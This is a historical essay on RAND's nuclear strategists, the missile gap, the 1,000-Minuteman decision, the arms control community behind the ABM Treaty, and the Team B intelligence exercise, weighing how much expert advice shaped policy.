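The US Army Air Forces set up Project RAND, short for research and development, in October 1945 to retain the kind of scientific talent that had helped win the war. It was to study "intercontinental warfare, other than surface". In 1948 RAND became a private non-profit corporation in Santa Monica, California, though the new US Air Force remained its main client for many years. Its best-known early report, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), opens with the number of the Air Force contract that paid for it and a notice that its conclusions were not official Air Force opinion. RAND's staff could therefore tell the Air Force that its plans were bad, but the Air Force was free to ignore them, and secrecy kept most of the work from anyone else who might have acted on it.

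Wartime operations researchers had mostly studied how to get more out of existing weapons. RAND's *systems analysis* was a method for choosing future forces. Analysts compared whole combinations of aircraft, bases, supply and defences, estimated what each would cost and achieve, and allowed for an enemy who would adapt to whatever the United States bought. The method gave civilians more standing. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so a general's combat experience was of limited help, and a civilian who could estimate a plan's cost and losses was hard to dismiss.

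### The bomber-basing study

In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND how to base the Strategic Air Command's nuclear bombers overseas. Charles Hitch, the head of RAND's economics division, offered the problem to Albert Wohlstetter, a new part-time consultant. Wohlstetter had studied mathematical logic, left his doctorate unfinished and managed research at a company that tried to mass-produce houses. At first he thought the basing question was a routine logistics problem.

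Under the existing plan for 1956 to 1961, the bombers would move in a crisis from about 30 American bases to about 70 installations abroad. Congress approved of the plan and had already appropriated $3.5 billion for bases in a single year. Wohlstetter, two economists and an aeronautical engineer compared it with alternatives. By their account, they considered four distances: from the bases to their targets, to good entry points into Soviet defences, to sources of supply, and to the places from which the enemy could attack. They then worked out how these distances affected the costs of supply and of extending the bombers' range, and how many bombers Soviet fighters would shoot down and a Soviet raid would destroy on the ground. Bases near the Soviet Union saved fuel, but Soviet bombers could reach them easily and with little warning.

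In such comparisons, Wohlstetter liked to settle doubtful assumptions in favour of the official plan, so that if it still did badly, its supporters couldn't blame the assumptions. In March 1953 the team recommended keeping the bombers in the United States in peace and war and using overseas bases mainly for refuelling. This would cost less and expose far fewer aircraft to a first strike.

Many officers resisted, so the team spent months giving briefings. They had help from General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, who, according to RAND, had asked them in 1952 to speed up the work. By late 1953 the Air Force had accepted the main conclusion. When the full 400-page report appeared in April 1954, the team had to relabel the official basing system the "formerly programmed system".

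The sequence is strong evidence of influence, since the experts made a specific recommendation, the officials opposed it, and the policy then changed in the recommended direction. A rival explanation is that the Air Force would have brought the bombers home anyway as longer-range aircraft entered service. Wohlstetter (1958) denied this in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, pointing out that the early B-52 had roughly the same radius as the older B-36 and that most of the force would need some use of overseas bases well into the 1960s. He had an interest in rejecting the rival explanation, but his point about range does weaken it. The advice was also easy for the Air Force to accept because it saved money and left the service's mission and bombers untouched.

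### "The Delicate Balance of Terror"

American bombers on the runway needed warning to escape an attack, and a Soviet missile would give almost none. In *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) concluded that the defences then planned for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against such a weapon. A longer secret study in 1956 made more than fifty recommendations, including underground missile silos, dispersed bases, and a "fail-safe" procedure under which bombers took off on an ambiguous warning but turned back unless ordered to attack. Paul Weidlinger, an engineer working with the team, designed a silo that could withstand a blast pressure of 200 pounds per square inch. Engineers had generally thought that structures could withstand 30 or 40 at most.

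Later users of the 1956 study's argument tended to drop its two qualifications. Wohlstetter's team wrote that the bombers' vulnerability did not mean that a Soviet attack was imminent, or even that the team expected one. They also wrote that matching the Soviet Union plane for plane was "irrelevant to the problem of deterrence", since extra bombers on the same exposed airfields would be destroyed with the rest.

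Wohlstetter then took the argument to the public, apparently out of frustration with the Air Force. In January 1959, *Foreign Affairs*, the journal most read by the American foreign policy elite, published "The Delicate Balance of Terror." The article disputed the common belief that nuclear weapons on both sides made war practically impossible. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that only a madman would attack a country with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, even if the attacker had ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that deterrence depended on how many bombs would get through after the attack. Even if the ten bombers were kept in extremely strong shelters at ten separate sites, he put the chance of any one of them surviving at about one in a million. Dispersal alone also favored the attacker on cost, since a missile costing perhaps $16 million could destroy an unprotected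 squadron costing $500 million.

A force able to strike second had to clear six hurdles. It had to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences there, and destroy its targets despite any shelters. A weapon that did well at one hurdle often did badly at another. The new Polaris submarines, for example, would be very hard to find, but it would also be hard to send them orders once an attack had destroyed the communication centres.

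Wohlstetter wrote that if each side could disarm the other by striking first, they would be like duellists in a Western, and waiting would be extremely risky for both. Protected forces removed the advantage of striking first and reduced the danger of accidental war. Thomas Schelling and others soon built a theory of arms control on this idea.

The argument was weaker on what Soviet leaders would do. Wohlstetter thought deterrence was a matter of comparing risks. A government facing defeat in a smaller war, or a revolt spreading from its satellites, might find a surprise attack the less dangerous choice. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from more than 20 million deaths in the Second World War. George Kennan, the diplomat who had shaped early American policy towards Moscow, called the American concern about surprise attack obsessive. Wohlstetter's calculations could not settle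 that disagreement, because they showed what an attacker might achieve but very little about whether it would want to attack.

### Sputnik and the Gaither report

On 4 October 1957, weeks after announcing a successful ICBM test, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. President Dwight Eisenhower already had a panel of outside experts studying whether to build fallout shelters. The panel was named after H. Rowan Gaither, the chairman of RAND's board, and Herman Kahn, a RAND analyst, was a consultant to it. It widened its task from shelters to nuclear strategy in general before presenting its report to Eisenhower in November.

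The panel warned that by 1959 the Soviet Union might be capable of an ICBM attack against which the Strategic Air Command would have almost no protection. It wanted to raise the planned number of American ICBMs from 80 to 600, to disperse and shelter the bombers, and to spend about $44 billion over five years, more than half of it on shelters for the population. RAND's framework explained why the number of Soviet missiles was alarming. A Soviet lead of a few hundred missiles could be fatal if that many could destroy the American bombers on their runways, but it would change little if American retaliation were certain.

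The report was secret, but in December the *Washington Post* published a long account of its alarming contents. Over the next three years columnists and senators turned the warning into a political issue. In August 1958 the columnist Joseph Alsop printed a forecast of about 1,000 Soviet ICBMs in 1961 against 70 American ones. Wohlstetter that year criticised Alsop's claim that a surprise attack would be almost impossibly difficult, which relied on more than ten times the true number of American bases in NATO countries. Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator and former secretary of the Air Force, told Eisenhower that official estimates of the Soviet force were too low. Symington's main informant was an executive at the company that made the Atlas missile. Another Democratic senator, John F. Kennedy, raised the missile gap in a Senate speech in August 1958 and then in his campaign for president.

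Eisenhower took some of the panel's advice but refused most of the spending. Wohlstetter described the results of the Sputnik scare as a slight increase in bomber and missile production, some enthusiasm for space travel, and a little more interest in teaching mathematics and physics. Eisenhower thought excessive military spending would damage the economy it was meant to protect. He also had photographs from U-2 spy planes, which had flown over the Soviet Union since 1956 and found no large missile deployment. The flights covered only part of the country and he kept them secret, so he had to ask voters to trust him when his opponents cited figures.

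Democrats made large gains in the congressional elections of 1958, though a recession helped them, and Kennedy won the presidency in 1960 by about a fifth of a percentage point. Robert McNamara, who became his secretary of defence, recalled in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that the missile gap had been a major issue in the campaign. The margin was so narrow that nearly any issue could have decided the result, so nobody can show that the missile gap did. Politicians could still conclude that doubting a Soviet lead was dangerous. In his farewell address Eisenhower gave his well-known warning about a "military-industrial complex", and also warned that public policy could become the captive of "a scientific-technological elite".

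### The forecasts and the satellite estimate

American intelligence agencies disagreed about the Soviet missile force throughout this period. A CIA memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), records the agencies' 1960 forecasts. In September 1961 the agencies issued a new joint estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which drew on photographs from the first spy satellites. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented.

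| Forecast | Soviet ICBMs or launchers, mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 (in September) | 75–125 |

The true number was lower still. Historians generally accept that the Soviets had four ICBMs deployed at an operational base. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who advised the government on nuclear war plans, later wrote that the September estimate had counted four Soviet ICBMs, all at Plesetsk, against about forty American ones, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists repeats his account. The declassified text gives a range of 10 to 25 launchers, so Ellsberg probably misremembered the document.

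Each service's forecast of Soviet missiles matched its interests. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, gave the highest forecast, and the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. The Army and Navy came closest to the actual number, but their forecasts were still more than ten times too high, and coming closest doesn't prove that they reasoned better.

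The CIA's error came mainly from assuming that the Soviet Union, which had a working ICBM, would deploy it steadily. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* explained that this first model was probably too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers, and that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had apparently decided to build only a few and wait for something better. Meanwhile, they had encouraged the world to believe that they had a large ICBM force. The agencies did find about 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of NATO targets in Europe, so America's allies faced a large missile threat even though the threat to the United States that Washington was debating barely existed.

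### Why 1,000 Minutemen?

McNamara took office in January 1961 and made the missile gap his first priority. He told WGBH years later that he and his deputy took three or four weeks to discover that there was a gap, but "exactly the reverse" of the one in the campaign. When he told reporters in February that he saw no missile gap, the White House disowned the remark. The discovery may have been less clear-cut than he remembered. As late as June 1961, the official estimate was still that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 ICBM launchers, which would have put it ahead of the United States in land-based missiles. The September estimate ended the argument within the government, and in October McNamara's deputy said publicly that the American force was much stronger.

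Kennedy had meanwhile sped up the missile programmes. In the spring of 1961 he tripled the rate of Polaris submarine construction and doubled the production capacity for Minuteman, a small solid-fuelled missile that could be kept ready to fire in an underground silo. By autumn the government had 600 Minutemen on order. The missile gap can help explain the spring decisions, made while the evidence was still in dispute, but it can't justify the increases that followed. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, which reached the White House in late September, recommended 900 Minutemen in silos and another 100 on mobile launchers by 1967. The final force was 1,000, all in silos, and *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*, a draft memorandum of 1965, confirmed that number.

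The official explanation was that the missiles were insurance, because the Soviet Union had the factories to build a large force. Yet in the same memorandum McNamara told Kennedy that the United States would detect any unexpectedly large Soviet build-up in time to respond, and that he was expanding Minuteman production capacity to more than 60 a month so that it could respond. If he believed both statements, he could have kept the production line ready and bought fewer missiles.

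McNamara's calculations were much more effective against the Air Force, which wanted 2,300 fixed Minutemen and 300 mobile ones by 1967. He compared what the forces he recommended and the larger ones the services wanted could destroy after a well-planned Soviet first strike. On middling assumptions, both would destroy 79 per cent of the industrial floor space in the largest Soviet cities. The larger forces would do better against military targets, destroying 25 per cent of protected missile sites instead of 7 per cent, but McNamara did not think these gains were worth about $10 billion over five years.

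Kennedy's advisers noticed that the argument also counted against McNamara's total. *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* (1961), which bears the name of Kennedy's military adviser Maxwell Taylor, presents the views of a group that included the secretary of state and the White House science adviser. Most of them thought McNamara's forces "exceed requirements that can be justified on purely military grounds", particularly in light of the new intelligence. They asked whether 29 Polaris submarines, which could threaten about 150 Soviet cities, might do as well as 41, which could threaten 200. They also expected that even McNamara's programme would take a major effort to sell, because so many Americans believed security required ever more missiles.

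The group's memorandum is good evidence that politics helped to set the number. *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* (1963), written two years later by the budget director, Kermit Gordon, provides more. Gordon attached estimates of how many Soviet citizens an American attack would kill in 1969. The expected figure was 115 million with no Minutemen, 158 million with 950, and 165 million with 1,400. He suggested that a slower build-up "may now be acceptable to the Congress and the public" if the president strongly supported it. The word "now" implies that it might not have been acceptable earlier.

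Desmond Ball, an Australian strategist, made the fullest case along these lines in *Politics and Force Levels* (University of California Press, 1980), which attributes the build-up to programmes inherited from Eisenhower, bargaining within the defence establishment and the politics of the missile gap. The journalist David Halberstam reported that McNamara called 950 missiles the smallest number he could take to Congress without getting murdered. The story is second-hand, but it fits the documents. A 2011 post on the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk calls 1,000 a "nice, round number". It draws on *Danger and Survival* (1988), in which McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, recounts the history of decisions about the bomb.

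Bureaucratic bargaining explains why the total fell well below the Air Force's request but above what the White House staff thought necessary. Congress and public opinion better explain why McNamara did not go lower once he knew the missile gap did not exist. He had already disappointed the Air Force, and Kennedy, who had campaigned on the claim that the Soviets were ahead, could hardly announce that Eisenhower's programme had been big enough. A force of about 600 or fewer dropped out of consideration, even though people close to Kennedy could see the military case for it.

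The group around Taylor also asked whether so large a force might lead the Soviet Union to build more than it otherwise would. They admitted the question was hard to analyse and suggested that the administration stress that the build-up was slowing. According to the CIA's *Intentions and Capabilities*, Soviet leaders made heavy sacrifices in the 1960s to match or exceed American missile deployments. It also says that American analysts, who had previously forecast far too many Soviet missiles, now tended to forecast too few. A smaller American force might not have restrained Moscow, but the government did not try to find out.

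### Kaplan and Kuklick

*The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), by the journalist Fred Kaplan, is the classic account of the strategists' power. It describes a small circle, centred on RAND, who worked out how to think about nuclear war, trained one another to think that way, and brought their ideas into the Pentagon when McNamara hired them. Bruce Kuklick disagrees. According to the publisher's summary of his book, *Blind Oracles* (2006), brilliant thinkers often supplied, at best, "a rationale for policies adopted for political reasons". Kuklick finds, according to a review in the history magazine Origins, that RAND carried little weight with Eisenhower, and that even the Air Force generally ignored its analysts unless their work supported a request for more money.

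The basing study is hard to reconcile with Kuklick's argument. Wohlstetter's team told the Air Force to abandon a plan that it and Congress both favoured, and proposed a cheaper alternative. If the Air Force had wanted only reasons to spend more, it would have had no use for the study.

Kuklick's view of the late 1950s is the more convincing one. *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a February 1959 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, then the magazine of the Air Force's main lobbying group, cited Wohlstetter to support a deterrent that "must be overwhelming — not marginal". Wohlstetter did want a stronger deterrent, but he had complained that the whole debate confused deterrence with matching Soviet weapons. He had also doubted the value of the government's most visible answer to Sputnik, putting Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe, where the Soviet Union could easily destroy them. The Air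 Force's supporters repeated his warnings but left out his advice about what to buy.

The numbers behind the missile gap came from intelligence analysts, the Air Force and a missile company, not from RAND's strategists, and politicians had their own reasons to repeat them. RAND made the numbers more frightening, though its staff seem to have had no better information than anybody else. Ellsberg and his colleagues were convinced the gap was real, and he later counted his part in the affair among the worst mistakes of his life.

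Kaplan's account fits 1961 best. Hitch became the Pentagon's comptroller, with control over how it compared and paid for weapons, and two other RAND economists, Henry Rowen and Alain Enthoven, took posts in the department. These appointments may reflect what McNamara already believed, since he liked quantitative analysis long before he met anyone from RAND. But his memorandum to Kennedy contains specific RAND ideas. McNamara made Wohlstetter's central point when he wrote that the United States could outnumber the Soviet Union three to one in ICBMs and still have an inadequate deterrent if the missiles were "soft and concentrated".

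He also asked for protected reserves that could destroy Soviet cities "in a controlled and deliberate way" if necessary, while other weapons attacked bomber bases and missile sites. William Kaufmann, another RAND strategist, had long tried to interest the Air Force in such a plan, with little success. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, the Strategic Air Command briefed McNamara on its existing war plan on 3 February 1961, two weeks after Kennedy's inauguration. An automatic response under that plan could have killed up to 600 million people, many of them in neutral and allied countries. McNamara wanted an alternative, and when Kaufmann briefed him soon afterwards, he quickly took up the idea. This looks much like the sequence in Haas's theory, in which a shocked official turns to experts who already have an interpretation. It also fits Kingdon's theory, since Kaufmann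 was already promoting his proposal when McNamara learned of the problem.

Even this success had a consequence that Kuklick would recognise, because if American missiles had to destroy Soviet missiles, every new Soviet silo gave the Air Force a reason to ask for more Minutemen. Arms Control Wonk attributes McNamara's retreat from the idea to this open-ended list of targets. He adopted a standard called *assured destruction*, under which the United States needed only enough surviving weapons to devastate Soviet society. This standard gave him a reason to stop at 1,000 Minutemen, though by his own department's figures a considerably smaller force would have met it.

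## The nuclear arms control community and its opponents, 1958 to 1976

Under McNamara's standard of assured destruction, the United States was safe because it could retaliate. Soviet leaders would presumably feel safe only if they could retaliate too, so an American weapon that took this ability away might make war more likely, even if it was purely defensive. In 1972 the two governments acted on this reasoning and signed a treaty giving up nearly all defence against each other's missiles.

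Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) is the main application of epistemic-community theory to military strategy. Adler argues that a group of American experts worked out the reasoning behind nuclear arms control, that their government chose it as the basis for negotiations, and that it then spread to the Soviet Union. Leaders' expectations of nuclear war came from abstract models, which gave unusual power to the people who built them, but other experts could build models too. In 1976 a rival group, Team B, gained access to secret intelligence and told the government that Soviet leaders had never accepted the arms controllers' reasoning.

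### Military cooperation between enemies

In the 1950s most people who wanted to limit nuclear weapons hoped to abolish them, or at least greatly reduce their number. *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the young political scientist Morton Halperin, instead defined arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, less violent if it came, and cheaper to prepare for. The two sides could remain enemies as long as both wanted to avoid a war that neither had chosen. Schelling and Halperin shared Wohlstetter's view that the ability of nuclear forces to survive an attack mattered more than their size. A treaty could therefore do harm if it cut forces so far that one surprise attack could destroy them, and could do good even if it allowed more submarines.

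Many officers found this perverse, and the historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Adler quotes, explains why. If vulnerable American forces endangered the Soviet Union by making Americans trigger-happy, then vulnerable Soviet forces endangered the United States in the same way. It seemed to follow that the United States should not aim at Soviet missiles, or even defend its own cities.

Defending cities could make an attack more tempting, as a simple example shows. Suppose that countries A and B each have 1,000 single-warhead missiles, and that whoever attacks first destroys nine-tenths of the other's missiles. A builds a defence that can stop up to 80 warheads. The table gives the number of warheads that reach A.

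| | A has no defence | A can stop 80 warheads |
|---|---|---|
| B attacks first | 1,000 | 920 |
| A attacks first and B retaliates | 100 | 20 |

A's defence makes almost no difference if B attacks first, but it stops most of B's retaliation if A attacks first, because B then has so few missiles left to send. The defence is therefore most useful to a country that plans to strike first, and B's leaders will notice this whether or not A has such a plan. They might fire their missiles in a crisis rather than risk losing them, and they would probably build more in peacetime. To get 100 warheads past A's 80 interceptors after a first strike, B needs 180 surviving missiles. If the new missiles are as exposed as the old ones, B has to add 800 missiles aimed at A, increasing its force from 1,000 to 1,800.

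B could also restore its deterrent by putting 80 missiles in submarines that A cannot find, which would alarm A much less. Some defences have the opposite effect. If B protects its missile silos instead of its cities, more of its missiles would survive an attack, so A has less reason to launch one. The argument is least convincing on psychology. It assumes that a leader who would not risk losing 100 cities might risk losing 20, but such a leader would probably refuse both risks.

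### The Cambridge seminars and the Pentagon

Economists and strategists, many with links to RAND, brought Wohlstetter's argument about survivable forces to the new field. Scientists and engineers brought experience from wartime laboratories and, after Sputnik, direct access to Eisenhower through a White House advisory committee. One of them, Jerome Wiesner of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had directed the staff of the Gaither study. The study's report did much to spread alarm about Soviet missiles, but working on it convinced Wiesner that no defensive effort could prevent enormous loss of life in a major nuclear war as long as the Soviet Union tried to match the United States.

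In late 1958 experts from East and West met in Geneva to discuss how to prevent surprise attacks. According to a study that Adler cites, the Western experts often expected to persuade their Eastern counterparts by logical argument. They failed, and some of the Americans came home aware that their own government had not worked out what it wanted. Over the next two years, participants in seminars and summer studies in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, developed a theory of arms control. The journal *Daedalus* published a special issue on arms control in autumn 1960. An enlarged version came out as a book in early 1961 and sold out a printing of 20,000 copies.

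Adler finds that this community was a coalition. Some members thought war would come if an aggressor saw a chance of winning, and they wanted a strong deterrent. Others thought it would come through fear, accident or misreading, and they wanted restraint. Both groups supported weapons that could survive an attack, since these would discourage an aggressor and calm a frightened government. Haas's definition of an epistemic community requires shared causal beliefs, but these experts had a common policy despite disagreeing about the causes of war. That policy kept them together until they had to choose between a strong deterrent and restraint.

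Several of them soon took government posts. Kennedy made Wiesner his science adviser in 1961 and set up the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency the same year. John McNaughton, a Harvard law professor close to Schelling, became one of McNamara's main aides, and Halperin joined the Pentagon in 1966. McNamara came to describe the arms race as a cycle of action and reaction with "a kind of mad momentum".

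Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, could not stop the government from building a missile defence. In September 1967 he gave a speech explaining that a defence against the Soviet Union would only provoke it into building more missiles. In the same speech he announced Sentinel, a lighter system at 17 sites, supposedly to protect the country against China. President Lyndon Johnson had decided to build it despite the experts' arguments because he was under pressure from the military chiefs and Congress, with an election a year away.

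Richard Nixon redesigned the system in 1969 as Safeguard, which mainly protected Minuteman silos. By then many scientists had taken their objections to Congress. Herman Kahn, the RAND veteran, complained that about 90 per cent of the scientists who normally spoke publicly on defence opposed the system. In August an amendment to block Safeguard failed in the Senate on a 50 to 50 vote.

Safeguard also broke up the coalition. Wohlstetter supported it because it would protect the missiles that deterrence required, while Wiesner co-edited a book against it. Paul Nitze, who had worked on the Gaither report, organised a lobby for it. Donald Brennan, who had edited the book that grew out of the *Daedalus* issue, turned against the whole approach and popularised the abbreviation MAD, for "mutual assured destruction".

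### How the idea reached Moscow

According to Adler, the idea reached the Soviet Union through unofficial meetings. The best known were the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both blocs and began in 1957 in the Canadian village of that name. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who had quit Los Alamos, helped to organise them. The Dartmouth conferences started in 1959, and a Soviet-American study group led by Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, met for ten years from 1965. At the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964, the American physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race. The paper seems to have had little immediate effect, and that November the Soviet army paraded what looked like an interceptor missile.

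Three years later the argument had still not persuaded top Soviet leaders. In June 1967 Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, and McNamara explained over lunch why both sides should limit defences. As McNamara later told it, Kosygin replied angrily that defending one's people was moral and that offensive weapons were the problem. Yet when formal arms talks began in November 1969, Soviet negotiators were ready to discuss limits on defences, and for a time they wanted an agreement that covered only defences. In 1971 a Soviet journal of American studies published an article on "strategic sufficiency", the Nixon administration's term.

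The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972 allowed each country two defended sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site. The treaty also banned systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. Its preamble repeats the arms control community's claim that limiting defences would help to curb the race in offensive weapons and reduce the risk of nuclear war. Few people would think of that claim without knowing the community's theory, so its presence in the treaty is good evidence of the community's influence.

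Richard Pipes, the Harvard historian of Russia who led the 1976 Team B exercise, was one of the community's fiercest critics, but he also thought it powerful. In *Team B*, Pipes (1986) wrote that scientists had acquired "a dominant voice" in American nuclear strategy and kept it for nearly a quarter of a century. He considered their influence a disaster. He argued that they had excluded Edward Teller and others who disagreed, and that Soviet participants at Pugwash and Dartmouth had told the Americans what they wanted to hear. Pipes had a reason to exaggerate the scientists' power, since it supported his argument that experts had misled the country. But Adler, who disagreed with him about almost everything else, also concluded that the community had shaped the policy.

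### Cost, technology and parity

The treaty may have a simpler explanation, which is that missile defence was expensive and technically weak. In his 1967 speech, McNamara put the price of a full system at about $40 billion. Decoys could confuse the radars, and an attacker could overwhelm the interceptors by adding warheads. The Americans completed one Safeguard site, in North Dakota, in 1975 and shut it down within months. McNamara's speech fits this explanation well. He said that money was not the obstacle and that the country would gladly pay several times as much for an impenetrable shield, the kind of defence that a strict believer in the new theory should have worried about most.

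A treaty limiting missile defences made sense because each side feared that the other's defences might improve, and was already adding warheads in case they did. If defences had been simply useless, each government could have declined to build them without a treaty. The bans on space-based and mobile systems are hard to explain as a way of saving money, since neither country was about to deploy them.

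Soviet parity is a stronger rival explanation. In the early 1960s an agreement to stop building missiles would have left the Soviet Union far behind the United States. By about 1969 it had caught up in the number of missiles, so an agreement would confirm its equality. CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* describes an official American estimate from June 1958, long before the Cambridge seminars, which predicted that Soviet interest in serious negotiations might grow once the country had a substantial ICBM force. The estimators reasoned from relative power, without any theory of stable deterrence.

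Adler accepts that Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign. They thought the Americans had a strong technological lead, saw that missiles with several warheads were about to change the balance, and wanted better relations with the West and savings for the civilian economy. Specialists on Soviet doctrine also date a change in Soviet military thinking to between 1964 and 1966, before the Glassboro summit. Pugwash could have contributed to this change, given the dates, but Soviet planners may have had reasons of their own.

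Parity explains why the Soviet Union was willing to sign an arms control agreement around 1970. It explains much less well why that agreement limited defences, since an equal power could have limited offensive missiles and kept defending its cities, as Kosygin had proposed. The expert community probably influenced the content of the agreement far more than the decision to have one. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives experts no special role and explains success and failure by how desirable and feasible limits are. Desirability depends on a weapon's military value compared with its horrors, which include any destabilising effect. The horror of poison gas is obvious, but an interceptor that shoots down nuclear warheads looks benign until someone works through a calculation like the one above.

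### The selection of Team B

The arms controllers assumed that the Soviet Union wanted deterrence and would stop when it had enough. American intelligence analysts assumed much the same, which helps explain why they forecast too few Soviet missiles in the 1960s. No agency dissented from a 1964 estimate that the Soviet Union would not aim to match the total number of American missiles and bombers. Raymond Garthoff, a former intelligence analyst and arms control negotiator, writes in the CIA retrospective that the analysts' reluctance to predict a larger buildup is "difficult to understand", since the United States had built far more than deterrence required.

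In 1974 Wohlstetter published evidence of these underestimates. At about the same time, by Pipes's account, the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet defence spending from 6–8 per cent of national output to 11–13 per cent. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of executives, retired officers and other public figures, included several critics of arms control. In August 1975 it asked President Gerald Ford to let outsiders examine the same secret data as the government's analysts.

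William Colby, the director of central intelligence, resisted, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976. Lawrence Korb, a former Pentagon official, blames pressure from Ford and the Pentagon in *It's Time to Bench 'Team B'*, published in the Los Angeles Times. Ford faced a strong conservative challenger in that year's primaries, and the Pentagon was hostile to détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow. Pipes says an internal CIA review of the previous ten years had been so damning that Bush had no choice. Both accounts could be true. The agency had also become easier to challenge. Pulcini's *Breaking the ONE* places the episode within a longer change in how the government produced its estimates. In 1973 Colby had abolished the office whose board reviewed the estimates collectively and replaced it with individual officers who had no staff.

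The exercise involved three outside teams. Two examined missile accuracy and air defence, which were technical questions, and worked fairly well with the official analysts. The third examined Soviet objectives, and the name Team B usually refers only to this group. Pipes chose two people from the CIA's list of candidates, who were mostly officers and defence scientists. He proposed nine others, and the agency accepted seven, including Nitze, the young official Paul Wolfowitz and a retired head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency. When Pipes asked whether the team should judge between competing views or argue for one, officials told him to make the strongest case he could if he disagreed with the official estimate.

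### What the team concluded

The team's report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), rejected the arms control framework almost entirely. It held that the Soviet build-up exceeded what mutual deterrence required and that Soviet leaders were preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. According to the report, they had never adopted mutual assured destruction, and ideas such as stability and parity played no noticeable part in their military thinking. Adler treats the ABM Treaty as the arms control community's greatest success, but the team thought it helped Soviet leaders to pursue "assured survival of the USSR and assured destruction for its major adversary".

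Garthoff's retrospective compares the forecasts with what later became known:

| Subject | Team B in 1976 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers by 1984 | 500 | 235 |
| Mobile missile defence | The Soviet Union would field one | It did not |
| SS-16 mobile ICBM | The official forecast of a small force was too complacent | None deployed |
| SS-20 medium-range missile | Conversion to an ICBM was a serious concern | None converted |
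| Military spending | The civilian economy would not restrain it | Leaders had just slowed it and did not speed it up for nine years |

All of these errors exaggerated the threat. Garthoff had helped to negotiate the ABM Treaty, so he was not neutral, but the numbers do not depend on his opinions. Team B's reasoning about submarines was worse than its forecasts. American intelligence had found no sign of a Soviet method for detecting submarines without sound, and the team regarded this lack of evidence as ominous. Since evidence of such a method would also have alarmed the team, no finding could have lowered its estimate of the threat.

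In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence accepted outside review as legitimate but found that the team's composition had "predetermined" the outcome. It also faulted the CIA for sending fairly junior analysts to debate prestigious and articulate opponents. One member, Senator Gary Hart, called the exercise little more than camouflage for an attempt to force a bleaker estimate.

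### The case for Team B

Two other senators on the committee defended the team. Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought it was meant to be one-sided. If the aim was to find out why earlier estimates had misled the government, it made sense to ask people who had disagreed with them, just as a similar exercise in 1962 might have recruited analysts who had doubted the missile gap. Malcolm Wallop complained that the committee had judged the procedure while refusing to say who was right about the Soviet Union. He thought accuracy mattered most in an estimate, and that for ten years the official ones had not reflected the Soviet build-up.

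Pipes argued that analysts cannot interpret a weapon without some view of its owner, just as buying a knife means one thing if the buyer is a chef and another if he leads a street gang. He thought American analysts imagined what they would do in the Soviets' position, a habit known as mirror-imaging. In his view, they should have read Soviet military journals, which discussed how to win a nuclear war and largely ignored American theories of deterrence. The two groups had different tests of validity, in Haas's sense, since one relied mainly on satellite data and the other gave great weight to doctrine and history.

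Much of this criticism is fair. The official analysts did project American ideas onto Moscow, and Garthoff describes other cases, such as their failure to see how important missiles aimed at Europe were to Soviet planners. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted that a large radar at Krasnoyarsk violated the ABM Treaty. But Pipes's evidence showed only that Soviet officers planned to win a war if one came, as officers generally do, and not that the political leaders expected to win one or were willing to start it.

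Moynihan's comparison also has a weakness. In 1976 the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the official estimate in the opposite direction from Team B, arguing that Soviet leaders did not see a war-winning capability as a practical objective. Its view has held up much better than Team B's, but nobody appointed an outside team to argue for it. A government can challenge its analysts from either side, but the advisory board wanted only the argument that they had understated the Soviet threat.

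Opinion on the B Team exercise still divides along political lines. CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977) asked whether to discard the team's report or treat it as "a useful but unsteady step in the right direction". The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprinted parts of the report and warned that some of the faults the report identified still distort American assessments of adversaries.

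### From Team B to the Reagan administration

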